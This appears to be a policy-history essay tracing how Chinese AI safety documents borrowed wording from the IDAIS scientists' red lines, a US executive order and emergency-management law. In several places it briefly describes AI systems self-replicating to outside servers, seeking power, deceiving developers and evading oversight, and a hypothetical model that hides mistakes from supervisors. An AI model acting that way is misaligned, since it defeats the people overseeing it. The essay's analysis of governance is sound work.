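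The closing table's only technical countermeasure for this risk is that AI systems in key sectors, such as government departments and critical infrastructure, should have "high-efficient emergency management and control measures". The power company or ministry that uses the AI is responsible for these measures. If a laboratory trained a model that could copy itself to outside servers, the countermeasure would not apply until somebody installed the model in a key sector, and by then copies might be running elsewhere.

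TC260 was much more practical about weapons and proposed specific safeguards. It told developers to keep sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of their training sets. It also wanted companies to remove features that people might abuse and to be able to trace what customers end up using a system for.

TC260 did not forbid any type of AI behaviour in the way the scientists did. The nearest thing to a ban is the rule that AI systems should not provide services beyond a "preset scope", which would apply equally to a bank's chatbot that starts giving medical advice. Neither "red line" nor "early warning" appears in the English text. "Loss of control" appears once, in a passage on self-driving, medical diagnosis and similar uses, where it means a malfunction that results from improper use or an outside attack. TC260 did tell users in key sectors to keep AI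 "subject to human control", but that requirement dates from the 2021 ethical norms.

Self-awareness is the oddest item on TC260's list. The scientists in Beijing had not mentioned it, and a system could copy itself or acquire money and computers without being conscious. The idea may well have come from Chinese testers. Concordia AI reports that in April 2024, five months before the Framework appeared, an industry alliance and a think tank under the industry ministry launched a safety benchmark with questions on AI "consciousness", such as whether a model had anti-human inclinations.

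### TC260's own list of February 2024

On 29 February 2024, eleven days before the scientists issued their red lines, TC260 released *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a technical document for companies that offer chatbots or image generators to the Chinese public. In the document's general provisions, the committee told these companies to pay close attention to long-term risks and to be cautious with AI that "may have the ability to deceive humans, self-replicate, and self-modify". It also told them to focus on the danger that people might use generative AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons.

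The Chinese original, TC260's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2024), names the three abilities as 欺骗人类, 自我复制 and 自我改造. (The English titles differ because Georgetown University's translators and TC260 chose different words for *anquan*.) TC260 used the same term for self-replication, 自我复制, in the loss-of-control passage of Framework 2.0, as quoted in Tsinghua CISS's glossary.

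Four of the five subjects on the scientists' list were therefore in a TC260 text before the scientists published the list. Only power seeking was missing. A Chinese participant might have shown somebody at TC260 a draft of the red lines in February, but there is no sign of that, and the committee had plenty of published material to draw on.

TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023), dated 11 October 2023, has the same general provisions without the sentence, so TC260 must have added it in the following four and a half months. The first IDAIS meeting, at Ditchley, took place in that period, and the timing therefore does not rule out influence from the dialogues. But the Ditchley signatories had published only general warnings and no list of dangerous abilities.

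Before companies register a product, they must assess it against the requirements in chapters 5 to 8 of TC260's February document, and Concordia AI reports that regulators get access to the model before release to check the results. The sentence on long-term risks is in chapter 4, so the assessment doesn't cover it.

Companies must test for 31 risks listed in an appendix, including incitement to subvert state power, ethnic discrimination and the disclosure of trade secrets. TC260 recommends a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Staff must draw at least 1,000 of them at random and check the model's answers by hand, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. None of the risks concerns a model that deceives its developers or copies itself, so a company could pass the assessment without considering either behavior.

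### Phrases from an American executive order

On weapons and cyberattacks, the Framework matches a US executive order much more closely than it matches the IDAIS statement. Executive Order 14110 on AI, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, defined dual-use foundation models as large general-purpose models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, and gave three examples of such tasks. IAPS (2024), an American think tank, quotes the definition in a submission to the US standards agency. Item 3.2.2(c) of the Framework, on the "misuse of dual-use items and technologies", parallels this definition.

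| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Framework 1.0, September 2024 |
|---|---|
| Risk to "security, national economic security, national public health or safety" | Risk to "national security, economic security, and public health security" |
| "lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts to design, synthesize, acquire, or use" weapons | "reducing the capability requirements for non-experts to design, synthesize, acquire, and use" weapons |
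| "automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation against a wide range of potential targets" | "a wide range of potential targets through methods like automatic vulnerability discovering and exploiting" |
| Evasion of human control or oversight by means such as deception | No counterpart |

The Framework and the American text use the same four verbs in the same order, then make the same point about automated discovery of vulnerabilities. Two groups of drafters are very unlikely to have done this independently. The Framework's clumsier English is what we would expect if the phrases had been translated from English into Chinese and back. A translator with the American text at hand would have written "barrier of entry" and "discovery and exploitation".

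TC260 did adapt the passage. It left out radiological weapons and added missiles, which Chinese officials usually group with nuclear, biological and chemical arms. It also dropped the third American example, AI that evades human oversight through deception.

This is the best-documented borrowing in the Framework, and it did not require a dialogue, since anyone at TC260 could read the order on the White House website. The committee's 2021 ethics guideline had already cited OECD principles. Chinese standards drafters seem to study foreign governments' rules routinely and reuse what suits them, even in a document that includes a complaint about "unilateral coercive measures" against China's chip supply.

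### Western safety writing in Chinese

The remaining parts of item 3.2.4(c), on resources, power and control, have no such obvious source, but the ideas were widely discussed. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported that outside testers had checked whether the model could replicate on its own and acquire resources. TC260's scenario begins with the same two steps in the opposite order. The scientists' statement does not mention resources.

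*Managing AI Risks* (2023), the preprint of a paper on extreme risks, appeared in October 2023. It argues that people may be unable to control autonomous AI systems once the systems pursue undesirable goals, and compares the problem with computer worms, which have long been able to spread and avoid detection. It also notes AI's progress in hacking, social manipulation, deception and strategic planning.

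The journal *Science* published the final version, "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", on 20 May 2024. A Chinese translation of the full text was online a week later, in Tsinghua University's *我院薛澜教授加入25位专家学者联名在Science杂志发表重磅文章《人工智能飞速进步背景下的极端风险管理》* (2024). The abstract, which Tsinghua University reproduced in English, warns of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". The translation was available for fifteen weeks before TC260 released its framework, so the drafters could have read it.

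The paper makes it harder to say what would count as influence from the dialogues. Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan are among its 25 authors, and all three signed the red lines. If a drafter took the idea of runaway AI from the paper, scientists from the dialogues influenced the Framework, but their meetings did not. Zhang, who claims that governments have used the IDAIS statements as a reference, would then be wrong about which document was used but roughly right about whose ideas were used.

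China had also signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, at a summit hosted by the UK. The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) listed misuse and loss of control among the risks of frontier AI.

Chinese media also carry a good deal of Western writing on the subject. A fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI collected 61 mainland Chinese items about four Western essays that predict superintelligent AI within a few years for *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (AI Frontiers, 2026). Of the items, 85 percent took no position on the essay they described. Two of the essays probably reached more than a million readers each. The best summaries came from AI Era and Synced, WeChat accounts with millions of followers.

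The editors mostly kept the warnings about AI and removed the politics. Only 43 percent of the items mentioned competition between the United States and China, although it is central to all four essays. A financial news service published a nearly complete translation of an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, but left out the paragraph that singles out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. A Chinese official who read about these ideas in the press would have found little to object to.

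The survey is limited as evidence about Framework 1.0 because three of the four essays appeared after September 2024. The fourth, Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness", came out that June and accounts for 13 of the items, some of them from a second wave of interest a year later. The survey also measured coverage and readership, so it provides little evidence about regulators. AI Frontiers relies on Sheehan's research to explain how foreign ideas reach them. According to that research, Chinese academics, journalists and company researchers digest foreign debates and pass them on to the people who write the rules.

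State media had already taken up the idea of runaway AI by then. In July 2024 the official news agency Xinhua published an article on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. According to Concordia AI, the article discussed agents that might deceive people, get round safety measures and escape human control. The month before, the chief executive of Moonshot AI had spoken at a Beijing conference about the possibility of a model with its own intentions. A TC260 drafter could therefore have picked up the idea from the news that summer.

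### The officials and the drafters

According to the organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the scientists met senior Chinese officials and company heads on the second day in Beijing, presented the red lines and discussed existential risk. It says the officials "expressed enthusiasm about the consensus statement". The announcement names one of the executives, Kai-Fu Lee of the start-up 01.AI, but none of the officials or their agencies.

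Which agency the officials came from matters more than their reported enthusiasm. Officials could be expected to show enthusiasm when receiving several Turing Award winners, and the organisers had every reason to report it. If any of the officials came from the CAC, the red lines reached the regulator that supervises TC260. If they came from the foreign ministry or the science ministry, the statement would have had to pass to another bureaucracy within a few months, and Chinese ministries do not readily take drafting advice from each other.

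TC260's English text of the Framework names no drafters, but the preface to the February document names 35 organisations and sixty people. The organisations include Tsinghua University, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a research institute of the police ministry, but not the Beijing Academy of AI, which co-hosted the scientists. The sixty people do not include Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan, Fu Ying or either of the two academy chairmen who took part in the Beijing meeting.

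One of the sixty is Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology. He later wrote an official explainer of Framework 2.0 and, according to Sheehan and Singer, singled out its treatment of extreme risks as one of the most important changes. So people in TC260's own circle cared about the subject. It is unknown whether the same group drafted Framework 1.0, but a committee that publishes every year would have little reason to recruit an entirely new group each time.

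MLex's *Update to China's AI framework* (2024) reports that Gao Lin, who heads the CAC's Cyber Security Coordination Bureau, praised the Framework as one of the government's "landmark achievements". An IDAIS participant with a contact in that bureau would have had a direct way to reach the people working on the Framework, but there is no public record of such a contact.

### Foreign readers

Some features of the Framework fit the signalling explanation. TC260 published an official English version at once and wrote in the opening paragraph that it wanted to promote consensus among governments and international organisations. It also backed a new AI governance body within the United Nations and proposed to study an "AI safety governance alliance" that would give developing countries more of a say.

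However, TC260 released the Framework on the first day of China Cybersecurity Week, a domestic event that the CAC runs each year for Chinese companies and the public. Sheehan and Singer point to the second version's release during the same event in 2025 and conclude that it was written mainly for Chinese standards bodies, ministries and developers. Their argument also applies to the first version, which consists mostly of instructions on matters such as data labelling, passwords and test reports.

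Diplomacy would also be a poor explanation for the sentence on runaway AI, which TC260 put on page 13, below the effects of AI on fertility. A government that wanted credit abroad for taking the danger seriously would display it prominently and use a name that foreigners recognise.

### How much the Beijing meeting could explain

Power seeking is the best remaining candidate for something the Framework took from the dialogues. It was the only one of the scientists' red lines missing from TC260's February text, and it appeared in the Framework six months after the scientists presented their list to officials. An official could have taken the statement back to the office, TC260 could have asked for material on long-term risks, and a drafter could then have added the missing item to the committee's own list. The scientists' reputation would have helped, since a drafter who wanted to write that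 machines may try to seize control could cite Andrew Yao if a superior objected.

Registration is the other proposal that may have come from the dialogues. In Beijing, the scientists asked governments to register AI models and training runs "above certain compute or capability thresholds". TC260 proposed registering systems "whose computing and reasoning capacities have reached a certain threshold", as well as those in certain industries. This was a change from the 2023 rules, which applied to public chatbots and image generators regardless of how powerful they were.

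But thresholds had become common by 2024. The executive order that TC260 had evidently read also required American companies to report on models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and the European Union's AI Act contained a similar rule. The scientists wanted governments to know about large training runs as well as finished models, but TC260 put registration under the management of AI applications and did not mention training runs.

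The omissions are harder to explain if TC260 borrowed from IDAIS. In February TC260 warned about AI that deceives people and modifies itself. In March the scientists set red lines against deception and self-improvement and presented them to Chinese officials. TC260's September list included neither. Drafters borrow selectively, so the omissions don't rule out borrowing, but anyone working from the Beijing statement would have had a new reason to keep both items. The executive order also covered deception, and it is unclear why TC260 dropped it.

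The meeting may have helped in a way that the wording doesn't show. Somebody at the CAC presumably had to approve a sentence about machines trying to seize control from humans, which can sound like science fiction. An official who had heard Bengio and Yao explain the danger in person might have hesitated less. But TC260 had already got a similar sentence approved in February, and in July the Party's Third Plenum had called for oversight of AI safety, which gave officials much more political protection than a statement by scientists.

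## Early warning: the Paris initiative and the Politburo session of 2025

The best case for the dialogues' influence rests on three texts written within eight months of each other. In September 2024 the scientists in Venice asked governments to set thresholds that would give early warning before an AI system crossed a red line. In February 2025 CnAISDA, the new network of Chinese research institutions, made the same request in Paris, partly in the same words. In April Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China should build a system of technology monitoring, early warning for risks and emergency response.

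The Paris text copies from the Venice statement, and several people contributed to both. The link between the Paris text and the Politburo session is much less certain, because Chinese officials were already applying the language of emergency planning to AI before Xi spoke.

### What the scientists asked for in Venice

The Venice meeting was about enforcing the five red lines that the scientists had named in Beijing six months earlier. They now had to work out how to tell when a system was about to cross one. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024) includes both the Chinese and English texts.

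The signatories wanted "early-warning thresholds", levels of capability at which a model may cross or come close to a red line. A model below the threshold would need only limited testing. The developer of a model above it would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Governments could forbid further training or release until independent experts had approved the safety case. After release, automatic checks would shut the model down if somebody ran it in conditions the safety case had not covered.

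Suppose the red line is self-copying, and testers divide the task into ten stages, from renting a server to starting a working copy. The threshold for an early warning might be six stages. A model that completed six in a laboratory test would not yet have copied itself, but its developer would have to stop and make the safety case before training it further.

The signatories said this built on voluntary commitments such as responsible scaling policies, in which AI companies promise stronger safeguards once their models reach certain capabilities. A Chinese official could therefore have learned about thresholds from the companies' own documents.

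Another Venice proposal, on emergencies, was for each country to set up an authority able to "detect and respond to" AI incidents and catastrophic risks. These authorities would work together on model registration, incident reports, "tripwires" and a global contingency plan.

The Chinese version is closer to later official language than the English. The translators rendered "detect and respond to" as "monitor and respond to" (监测和应对), and contingency plans as *yingji yu'an* (应急预案), the usual Chinese term for a government disaster plan. They translated "tripwires" as "early-warning trigger points" (预警触发点) in one passage and "early-warning mechanism" (预警机制) in another. The Chinese text therefore contains monitoring, early warning and emergency response, the three parts of Xi's later formula, but partly because the translators chose the standard Chinese vocabulary for disasters, which Party drafters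 also use.

### How CnAISDA came about

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, the British and American governments announced AI safety institutes, public bodies that would test advanced models. Some Chinese experts wanted a counterpart. Singer and colleagues, who interviewed dozens of people, found the first public sign of this interest at a Beijing Academy of AI conference in June 2024, where several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea. After the Third Plenum in July, groups in Beijing and Shanghai competed for the role, and people set up websites claiming to represent a Chinese institute. In September Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who had joined the Venice discussions remotely, showed a slide at the United Nations with the name "China AI Development and Safety Research Network".

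CnAISDA debuted on 11 February 2025 at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Xue Lan introduced it and Andrew Yao gave the keynote. Xue's institute at Tsinghua and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao heads, hosted the event. Fu Ying promoted the network at another event in Paris and in a newspaper article.

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) lists eight founding members: Tsinghua, Peking University, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Beijing Academy of AI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, and two think tanks under the industry ministry, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) and the China Center for Information Industry Development. According to IDAIS's published list of signatories, people from every member except the two think tanks had signed the Venice statement.

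The network's closeness to the government is harder to determine. Fu wrote that it had government support, but no official had publicly endorsed it by the spring of 2025. Singer and colleagues thought the sponsor might be the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planner. They found no separate staff or budget, and the website was only in English. The word order in the network's name also varies by audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese. A paper that CnAISDA handed out in Paris is therefore not a government document, even if it serves Chinese diplomacy.

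### From Venice to Paris

The paper was an initiative on international cooperation and contained six proposals, which Singer and colleagues reprint in both languages. The third is about early warning.

| | Venice, September 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | Politburo, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus on risks and red lines | Yes: 在风险和红线问题上进一步建立科学共识 | Yes: 在风险和红线方面进一步建立科学共识 | No |
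| Early warning, in English | "early-warning thresholds" | "early warning thresholds" | "early warning for risks" |
| Early warning, in Chinese | 预警阈值, early-warning thresholds | 进行预警, to give early warning | 风险预警, early warning for risks |
| What would set it off | A model's measured capability | A system that may pose catastrophic or existential risks | Not stated |
| What would follow | A safety case, perhaps with outside approval | Not stated | Emergency response |

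The two Chinese phrases in the first row both mean "to further establish scientific consensus on risks and red lines" and differ only in the word for "on". The English version of the Paris text lacks "further", so the drafters evidently took the phrase from the Chinese version of the Venice statement.

The opening paragraph of the Paris text also repeats wording from Venice. The scientists had written in Venice that countries had set up safety institutes one after another to "advance testing, research and standards-setting", and the Paris text uses the same Chinese phrase (推进测评、研究和标准制定工作). Singer and colleagues connect these three tasks with the functions that the British institute announced in 2023. The idea may have come from the British institute, but the Chinese wording is from Venice. The Venice and Paris texts also both argue that countries can cooperate on AI safety despite geopolitical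 tension.

The drafters left out most of what would have constrained a developer, including safety cases, independent audits and model registration. They also dropped the scientists' proposal for technical methods that would let countries check one another's claims. They gave the United Nations the central role and added help for developing countries and cooperation against terrorists' use of AI. They kept one strong demand, that the international community should be able to stop people from distributing and running dangerous models.

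Only the English version kept the thresholds. In it, foreign delegates read that CnAISDA wanted to "set early warning thresholds" for AI systems that might endanger humanity. The same clause in Chinese mentions only early warning about such systems, with no level of capability and no word for "threshold". This is unlikely to be a translator's mistake, because the Venice statement had already provided a Chinese term. Somebody may have thought that thresholds would commit China to measuring its own models, which CnAISDA was not set up to do, or two people may have edited the two versions separately.

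A Party official who read the Chinese version would not have learned what was distinctive about the scientists' proposal. Something similar had happened two months earlier, when 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, agreed to voluntary safety commitments. Concordia AI compared these with the commitments companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 and found that the Seoul version put more emphasis on critical risk thresholds. The Chinese organisers knew about thresholds, since CAICT, which works closely with the industry alliance behind the commitments, had referred the companies to OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies.

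### The case for influence on the leadership

At the Politburo's study sessions, which last about two hours, an outside expert usually lectures and then Xi speaks. State media publish a summary, known as a readout. In the readout of 25 April 2025, translated in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi says AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges". He calls for faster work on laws, regulations and ethical rules, and for "systems for technology monitoring, early warning for risks, and emergency response".

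Most of the readout is about chips, software, research and industry, but it still departed from how Xi had talked about AI before. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the session, Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI noted that the leadership had never before called AI risks unprecedented. They also thought it unusual for a document at this level to give safety a whole paragraph instead of a sentence or two.

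These changes led Singer and colleagues to suggest that the people behind CnAISDA were influencing the leadership. The same small group had signed the IDAIS statements, won support for a national network and presented it in Paris. Ten weeks later, Xi named specific measures of a kind that the group had been asking for. An anonymous writer in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, also found the new formula more specific than earlier policy statements and close to the Paris text, and concluded that the ideas of Yao and Xue were "finding resonance at the very top of the Party hierarchy".

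Xue is the most plausible link. He had signed the Venice statement and introduced CnAISDA in Paris. ChinaTalk reports that he has also lectured at three Politburo study sessions, most recently in 2019 on emergency management, the subject from which Xi's formula comes. If Party staff asked for advice on AI risks in early 2025, he was an obvious person to ask.

The timing is also consistent with a link between the Paris launch and the April study session. A professor who lectured at a study session in 2013 said the preparation had taken more than three months, and there can be up to three dress rehearsals. On that schedule, staff would have been preparing the April session when CnAISDA was launched in Paris. Chinese state media covered the launch extensively, so they could hardly have missed it.

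The Venice statement had also reached specialists who did not attend the meetings. After TC260 published Framework 1.0, experts at Zhongguancun Laboratory, a national laboratory, wrote a commentary on it for a journal under the state's information security evaluation centre. They described catastrophic AI risks as "unknown unknowns" and, according to Concordia AI, quoted the Venice meeting. This is better evidence of reach than a meeting with unnamed officials, because people close to the security bureaucracy used the statement in their own work.

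The argument as a whole is reasonable. The scientists developed a proposal, some of them built an institution with state backing, the institution repeated the proposal, and at least one of its founders had access to the leadership. The leader then adopted a policy that resembled the proposal.

Xi's use of the term "public good", however, should not count as evidence that the scientists influenced him. Singer wrote in DigiChina's collection that Xi had borrowed "global public good" directly from statements such as the one from Venice. But in Chinese, Xi said "international public good" (国际公共产品), while the scientists had written "global public good" (全球公共产品). The state news agency's English report used "global", which may be why readers of English noticed a match. ChinaTalk points to a larger difference. The scientists had called AI *safety* a public good, because everyone gains when somebody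 prevents a disaster, while Xi was talking about the benefits of AI itself, in a paragraph on helping developing countries acquire it.

### The language of disaster planning

Chinese emergency management ordinarily follows the sequence of monitoring, warning and response. The legislature revised China's 2007 Emergency Response Law on 28 June 2024, ten weeks before the Venice meeting. Chapter 4 of the revised law covers "monitoring and early warning" (监测与预警), and Chapter 5 covers emergency handling and rescue. China's AI policy had also used the phrase "early warning for risks" (风险预警) before, in the ethical norms of 2021.

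The leadership had linked AI to this field by July 2024, when the Third Plenum put its clause on AI safety in the passage on disaster relief and biosecurity. The plenum did not explain which risks it meant. According to Singer and colleagues, the official explainer mentioned employment, privacy and "the norms of international relations", all of which the State Council had already listed in its 2017 AI plan. But a senior official in Jiangsu province, writing in the *People's Daily*, connected the clause with "frontier safety technology" and control of general-purpose large models. So officials could interpret the clause as covering the risks that concerned the scientists.

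They certainly had to read it. Beijing Institute of Technology (2024), for example, put the decision first in that August's political study for its teachers, and no scientists' statement is distributed that way.

On 25 February 2025, two weeks after the Paris launch, the Central Committee and the State Council published a new national emergency plan to replace the one from 2005. The plan lists some twenty things for local governments and ministries to monitor. The list begins with the weather, includes animal diseases, food and drug safety and unusual movements in financial markets, and ends with "AI safety" (人工智能安全).

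If the information suggests that a disaster is likely, the plan tells officials to issue a red, orange, yellow or blue alert, depending on how urgent the threat is, how it is likely to develop and how much harm it could do. They send the alert by text message and emergency broadcast, and in remote places they may bang gongs, blow whistles and knock on doors. They can then evacuate people, move supplies or close schools. When the disaster happens, or looks certain to, they start the emergency response, which also has four levels.

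Such alerts cannot replace the scientists' thresholds, because a government could have an excellent alert system for AI accidents and still know nothing about a model that a company had not released. The plan sets no test for AI systems and does not include AI in its definitions of the four types of emergency. It does require officials to raise the response level quickly for extreme events of low probability and high risk. That rule would suit a runaway AI system, but it applies to any kind of disaster.

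Three days after the plan appeared, the Politburo held a study session on public safety. Concordia AI reports that the session grouped AI risks with disaster prevention, workplace safety, food and drug safety and cybersecurity, and favoured preventing harm in advance. By the end of February, the leadership had put AI among the things that officials must monitor for emergencies and had discussed it as a matter of public safety. Xi's formula in April was a small extension of this position, and the Paris initiative is not needed to explain it. The national emergency plan must also have been in draft long before CnAISDA's launch.

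Wagner and Zhou, who were among the first to notice how much was new in the April readout, also pointed to the 2021 norms and the emergency plan as precedents. They concluded that Xi had amplified existing policy without changing its direction. The rest of the readout supports them, because the Party's drafters were clearly working from their own earlier texts. Its last sentence repeats the words about governance frameworks and standards "based on broad consensus" that had passed from the 2021 norms into Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative. The aim of keeping AI "safe, reliable and controllable" goes back to the 2018 study session.

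Xue's background supports the domestic explanation as much as it supports influence from the dialogues. He chaired the committee behind the 2021 norms, and he had lectured the Politburo on emergencies five years before he took part in the Venice discussions. Emergency preparedness became one of the three main proposals at Venice, but nobody has said who suggested it. If Xue did, the Venice statement and Xi's speech resemble each other because both draw on Chinese emergency management.

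### What the Politburo heard

The lecturer on 25 April was Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University, a specialist in computer vision and pattern recognition who later also worked on robotics. In DigiChina's collection, Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) called him an old-school machine learning researcher. She took the choice as a sign that the Politburo was not especially interested in recent developments. The readout does not mention large language models, AI agents or artificial general intelligence, as it probably would have if the scientists' warnings had been the main topic.

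Zheng had not signed any of the three IDAIS statements published by then, but ChinaTalk shows that he had thought about danger in general terms. He has called AI a double-edged sword, noted that technology has sometimes caused "disasters for humanity", and asked for help from philosophy and law in dealing with the risks. He has also described machine self-awareness as one of the field's three great challenges, meaning a goal for researchers to reach. None of these remarks resembles a proposal for red lines or thresholds.

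Xinhua's readout records that Zheng "put forward work recommendations" and that the members discussed them, but the recommendations are not public. A speech he gave in July 2025 is evidence of his views then, but it does not establish what he said in April. Wagner and Zhou considered it plausible, though unconfirmed, that the session covered the most extreme risks. No public record shows that Xue, Yao or Fu advised on the session.

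The lecture may matter less than it seems. Party staff choose the expert and revise the text until it fits the leader's priorities, and ChinaTalk describes the sessions as occasions to settle and announce an existing view. An official drafting Xi's remarks therefore probably added early warning to them. That official may have read the Paris initiative, talked to Xue, or simply consulted the emergency plan published two months earlier. Only the plan would have supplied the whole formula, in the right order and already applied to AI.

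The scientists may have added urgency. Xi's drafters could take a procedure from the emergency plan, but it gave them no reason to call the risks of AI "unprecedented". Leading Chinese scientists, including Andrew Yao, had been saying something similar for eighteen months. Xi's remark may also reflect the success of DeepSeek, whose models had impressed the leadership that winter.

### The formula after April 2025

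The phrase soon entered government policy. In August 2025 the State Council issued its "AI+" opinions, a programme to spread AI through the economy, with a target of more than 70 percent adoption for AI agents and similar applications by 2027. In the opinions, the State Council repeated Xi's call for technology monitoring, early warning for risks and emergency response. The dangers it named in that passage were opaque models, hallucination (false output presented as fact) and algorithmic discrimination. These are problems with products already in use, and officials can watch for them without measuring whether a model is close to a red line.

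The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 has a chapter on a "healthy and orderly" (健康有序) environment for digital development. Xi had used the same words for AI at the April session, but they are standard Party language for growth under state guidance. "Healthy" development was already his theme when the Politburo first studied AI in 2018.

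## The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025

Three months after Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China needed early warning of AI risks, the World AI Conference in Shanghai published a plan for governing AI worldwide that does not mention early warning. The official English text of 26 July, *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, also omits "loss of control" and "red line". The Chinese text, in Huanqiu's *人工智能全球治理行动计划* (2025), does not contain *shikong* (失控, loss of control), *hongxian* (红线, red line) or *yujing* (预警, early warning) either, so the terms were not lost in translation.

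The Action Plan omits even the phrase "always under human control", although Xi had endorsed it in the Global AI Governance Initiative two years earlier and Premier Li Qiang made the same point when he opened the conference. The plan uses only "controllability" (可控性) and "safe and controllable" (安全可控), which can refer equally to a state's control over a technology or an operator's control over a machine.

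This leaves almost nothing in the plan to trace back to the dialogues. The plan fits the signalling explanation much better, except that a government that wanted to show foreigners how worried it was about AI had every reason to use the strongest words available.

### One paragraph on safety

Most of the plan's thirteen points are about spreading AI. The plan calls on governments to build data centres and clean power supplies, pool data, support open-source software, and use AI in farming, medicine and schools. It also calls on countries to remove "technology barriers" and let "non-sensitive technology resources" flow freely. The safety content is in point 10, apart from a few remarks elsewhere, such as a request that governments regularly assess the AI they use in public services.

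Under point 10, governments would assess AI risks promptly, prepare measures against them, and sort systems by type and level so that the riskier ones get closer attention. They would also set up a testing system, share information about threats, and prepare for emergencies. The plan calls for better protection of personal and training data, more spending on research, secure development standards, and models that people can interpret. It also proposes ways to trace AI services to prevent abuse, and open platforms where countries can exchange good practice.

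If a developer's tests suggested that a new model hides its mistakes from the engineers who supervise it, under point 10 the developer could warn other companies and the government could order more tests. Neither would have to act, because the drafters named no prohibited behaviour and no test result that obliges a developer to stop. Concordia AI found the safety proposals detailed but their practical effect uncertain, since the conference issued the plan in its own name and no government body has publicly taken charge of carrying it out.

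### The match with Framework 1.0

Nearly every clause of point 10 has a counterpart in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024).

| Action Plan, point 10 | Framework 1.0 |
|---|---|
| "propose targeted prevention and response measures" | "propose tailored preventive measures" (1.2) |
| "a widely recognized safety governance framework" | "broad consensus on a global AI governance system" (1.4) |
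| "categorized and tiered management approaches" | "tiered and category-based management" (5.1) |
| "a risk testing and evaluation system" | "a testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels" (5.1) |
| "emergency response of AI safety risks and threats" | "emergency response of AI safety risks and threats" (5.7) |
| "improve data security and personal information protection standards" | "improve AI data security and personal information protection regulations" (5.3) |
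| More investment in research and development | No general call for more money |
| "implement secure development standards" | "Secure development standards should be established and implemented" (4.1.1(b)) |
| "enhance the interpretability, transparency, and safety of AI" | "enhance the explainability and predictability of AI" (5.6) |
| "traceability management systems for AI services" | "a traceability management system for AI services" (5.2) |
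| "open platforms to share best practices" | "establishing open platforms", "best practices shared worldwide" (1.4) |

The phrase about emergencies is the best evidence of copying. "Emergency response of" is odd English, and the plan's Chinese text has only 威胁信息共享和应急处置机制, "mechanisms for sharing threat information and handling emergencies", without the words "AI safety risks". A translator working from that Chinese alone is very unlikely to have chosen the same eight English words as TC260's translator, so whoever produced the English version almost certainly had the Framework at hand. Pairs such as "targeted" and "tailored" are probably two translations of one Chinese word.

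Some of this wording, such as the phrase about a governance framework based on broad consensus, is older than the Framework. But the clause on secure development standards and the clumsy English suggest that the source was the Framework or a later text based on it.

The plan weakens the measures it takes from TC260. TC260 wanted to "implement" tiered management and "develop" a traceability system, whereas the plan only asks countries to "explore" (探索) both. The plan omits TC260's proposal to register systems above a threshold of computing capacity. It also omits the instruction that companies offering AI models abroad must obey export controls, which would have looked awkward in a plan that opposes technology barriers.

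More research funding is the only item in point 10 that the scientists had asked for and TC260 had not. Unlike the scientists, the drafters gave no figure, and the clause does not clearly limit the funding to safety research.

The plan's introduction also repeats earlier official language. The list "safety, reliability, controllability and fairness" appears in the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024), which the same conference issued a year earlier. That declaration also contains the phrase "unprecedented challenges, especially in terms of safety and ethics". Officials were therefore using "unprecedented" nine months before Xi applied it to AI risks at the Politburo session, which somewhat weakens the idea that he needed the scientists to suggest it. The plan's phrase, "unprecedented risks and challenges", exactly matches Xi's remarks in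 April 2025.

### The Shanghai Consensus

The fourth IDAIS meeting took place in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July, and the plan came out the next day. The scientists' statement, known as the Shanghai Consensus, came too late to influence it. But the statement's main demands had been public since 2023 and 2024, so the plan's drafters had enough time to include red lines if they had wanted to.

The meeting was about deception. The signatories wrote that some existing AI systems have shown "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Concordia AI noticed that earlier IDAIS statements had placed such dangers mostly in the future. According to the summary by IDAIS, the signatories made three demands:

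- Governments should require developers of advanced models to assure their safety, through rigorous evaluations, red-teaming (in which testers try to make a system misbehave) and monitoring before and after release.
- Countries should agree on red lines for AI behaviour that others can verify, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification.
- Researchers should develop systems that are safe by design, so that developers do not have to add safeguards afterwards.

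The plan's secure development standards faintly resemble the last demand, although such standards are normally about removing security flaws from software. The plan calls for testing but puts no duty on developers. It sets no red lines and creates no verification body. Its nearest proposal is "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment", through which one country could accept another's test results. Noema reports that in Venice the scientists had again linked market access to safety standards, but to apply pressure. Mutual recognition would instead make it easier to sell AI abroad, whether or not the tests covered deception.

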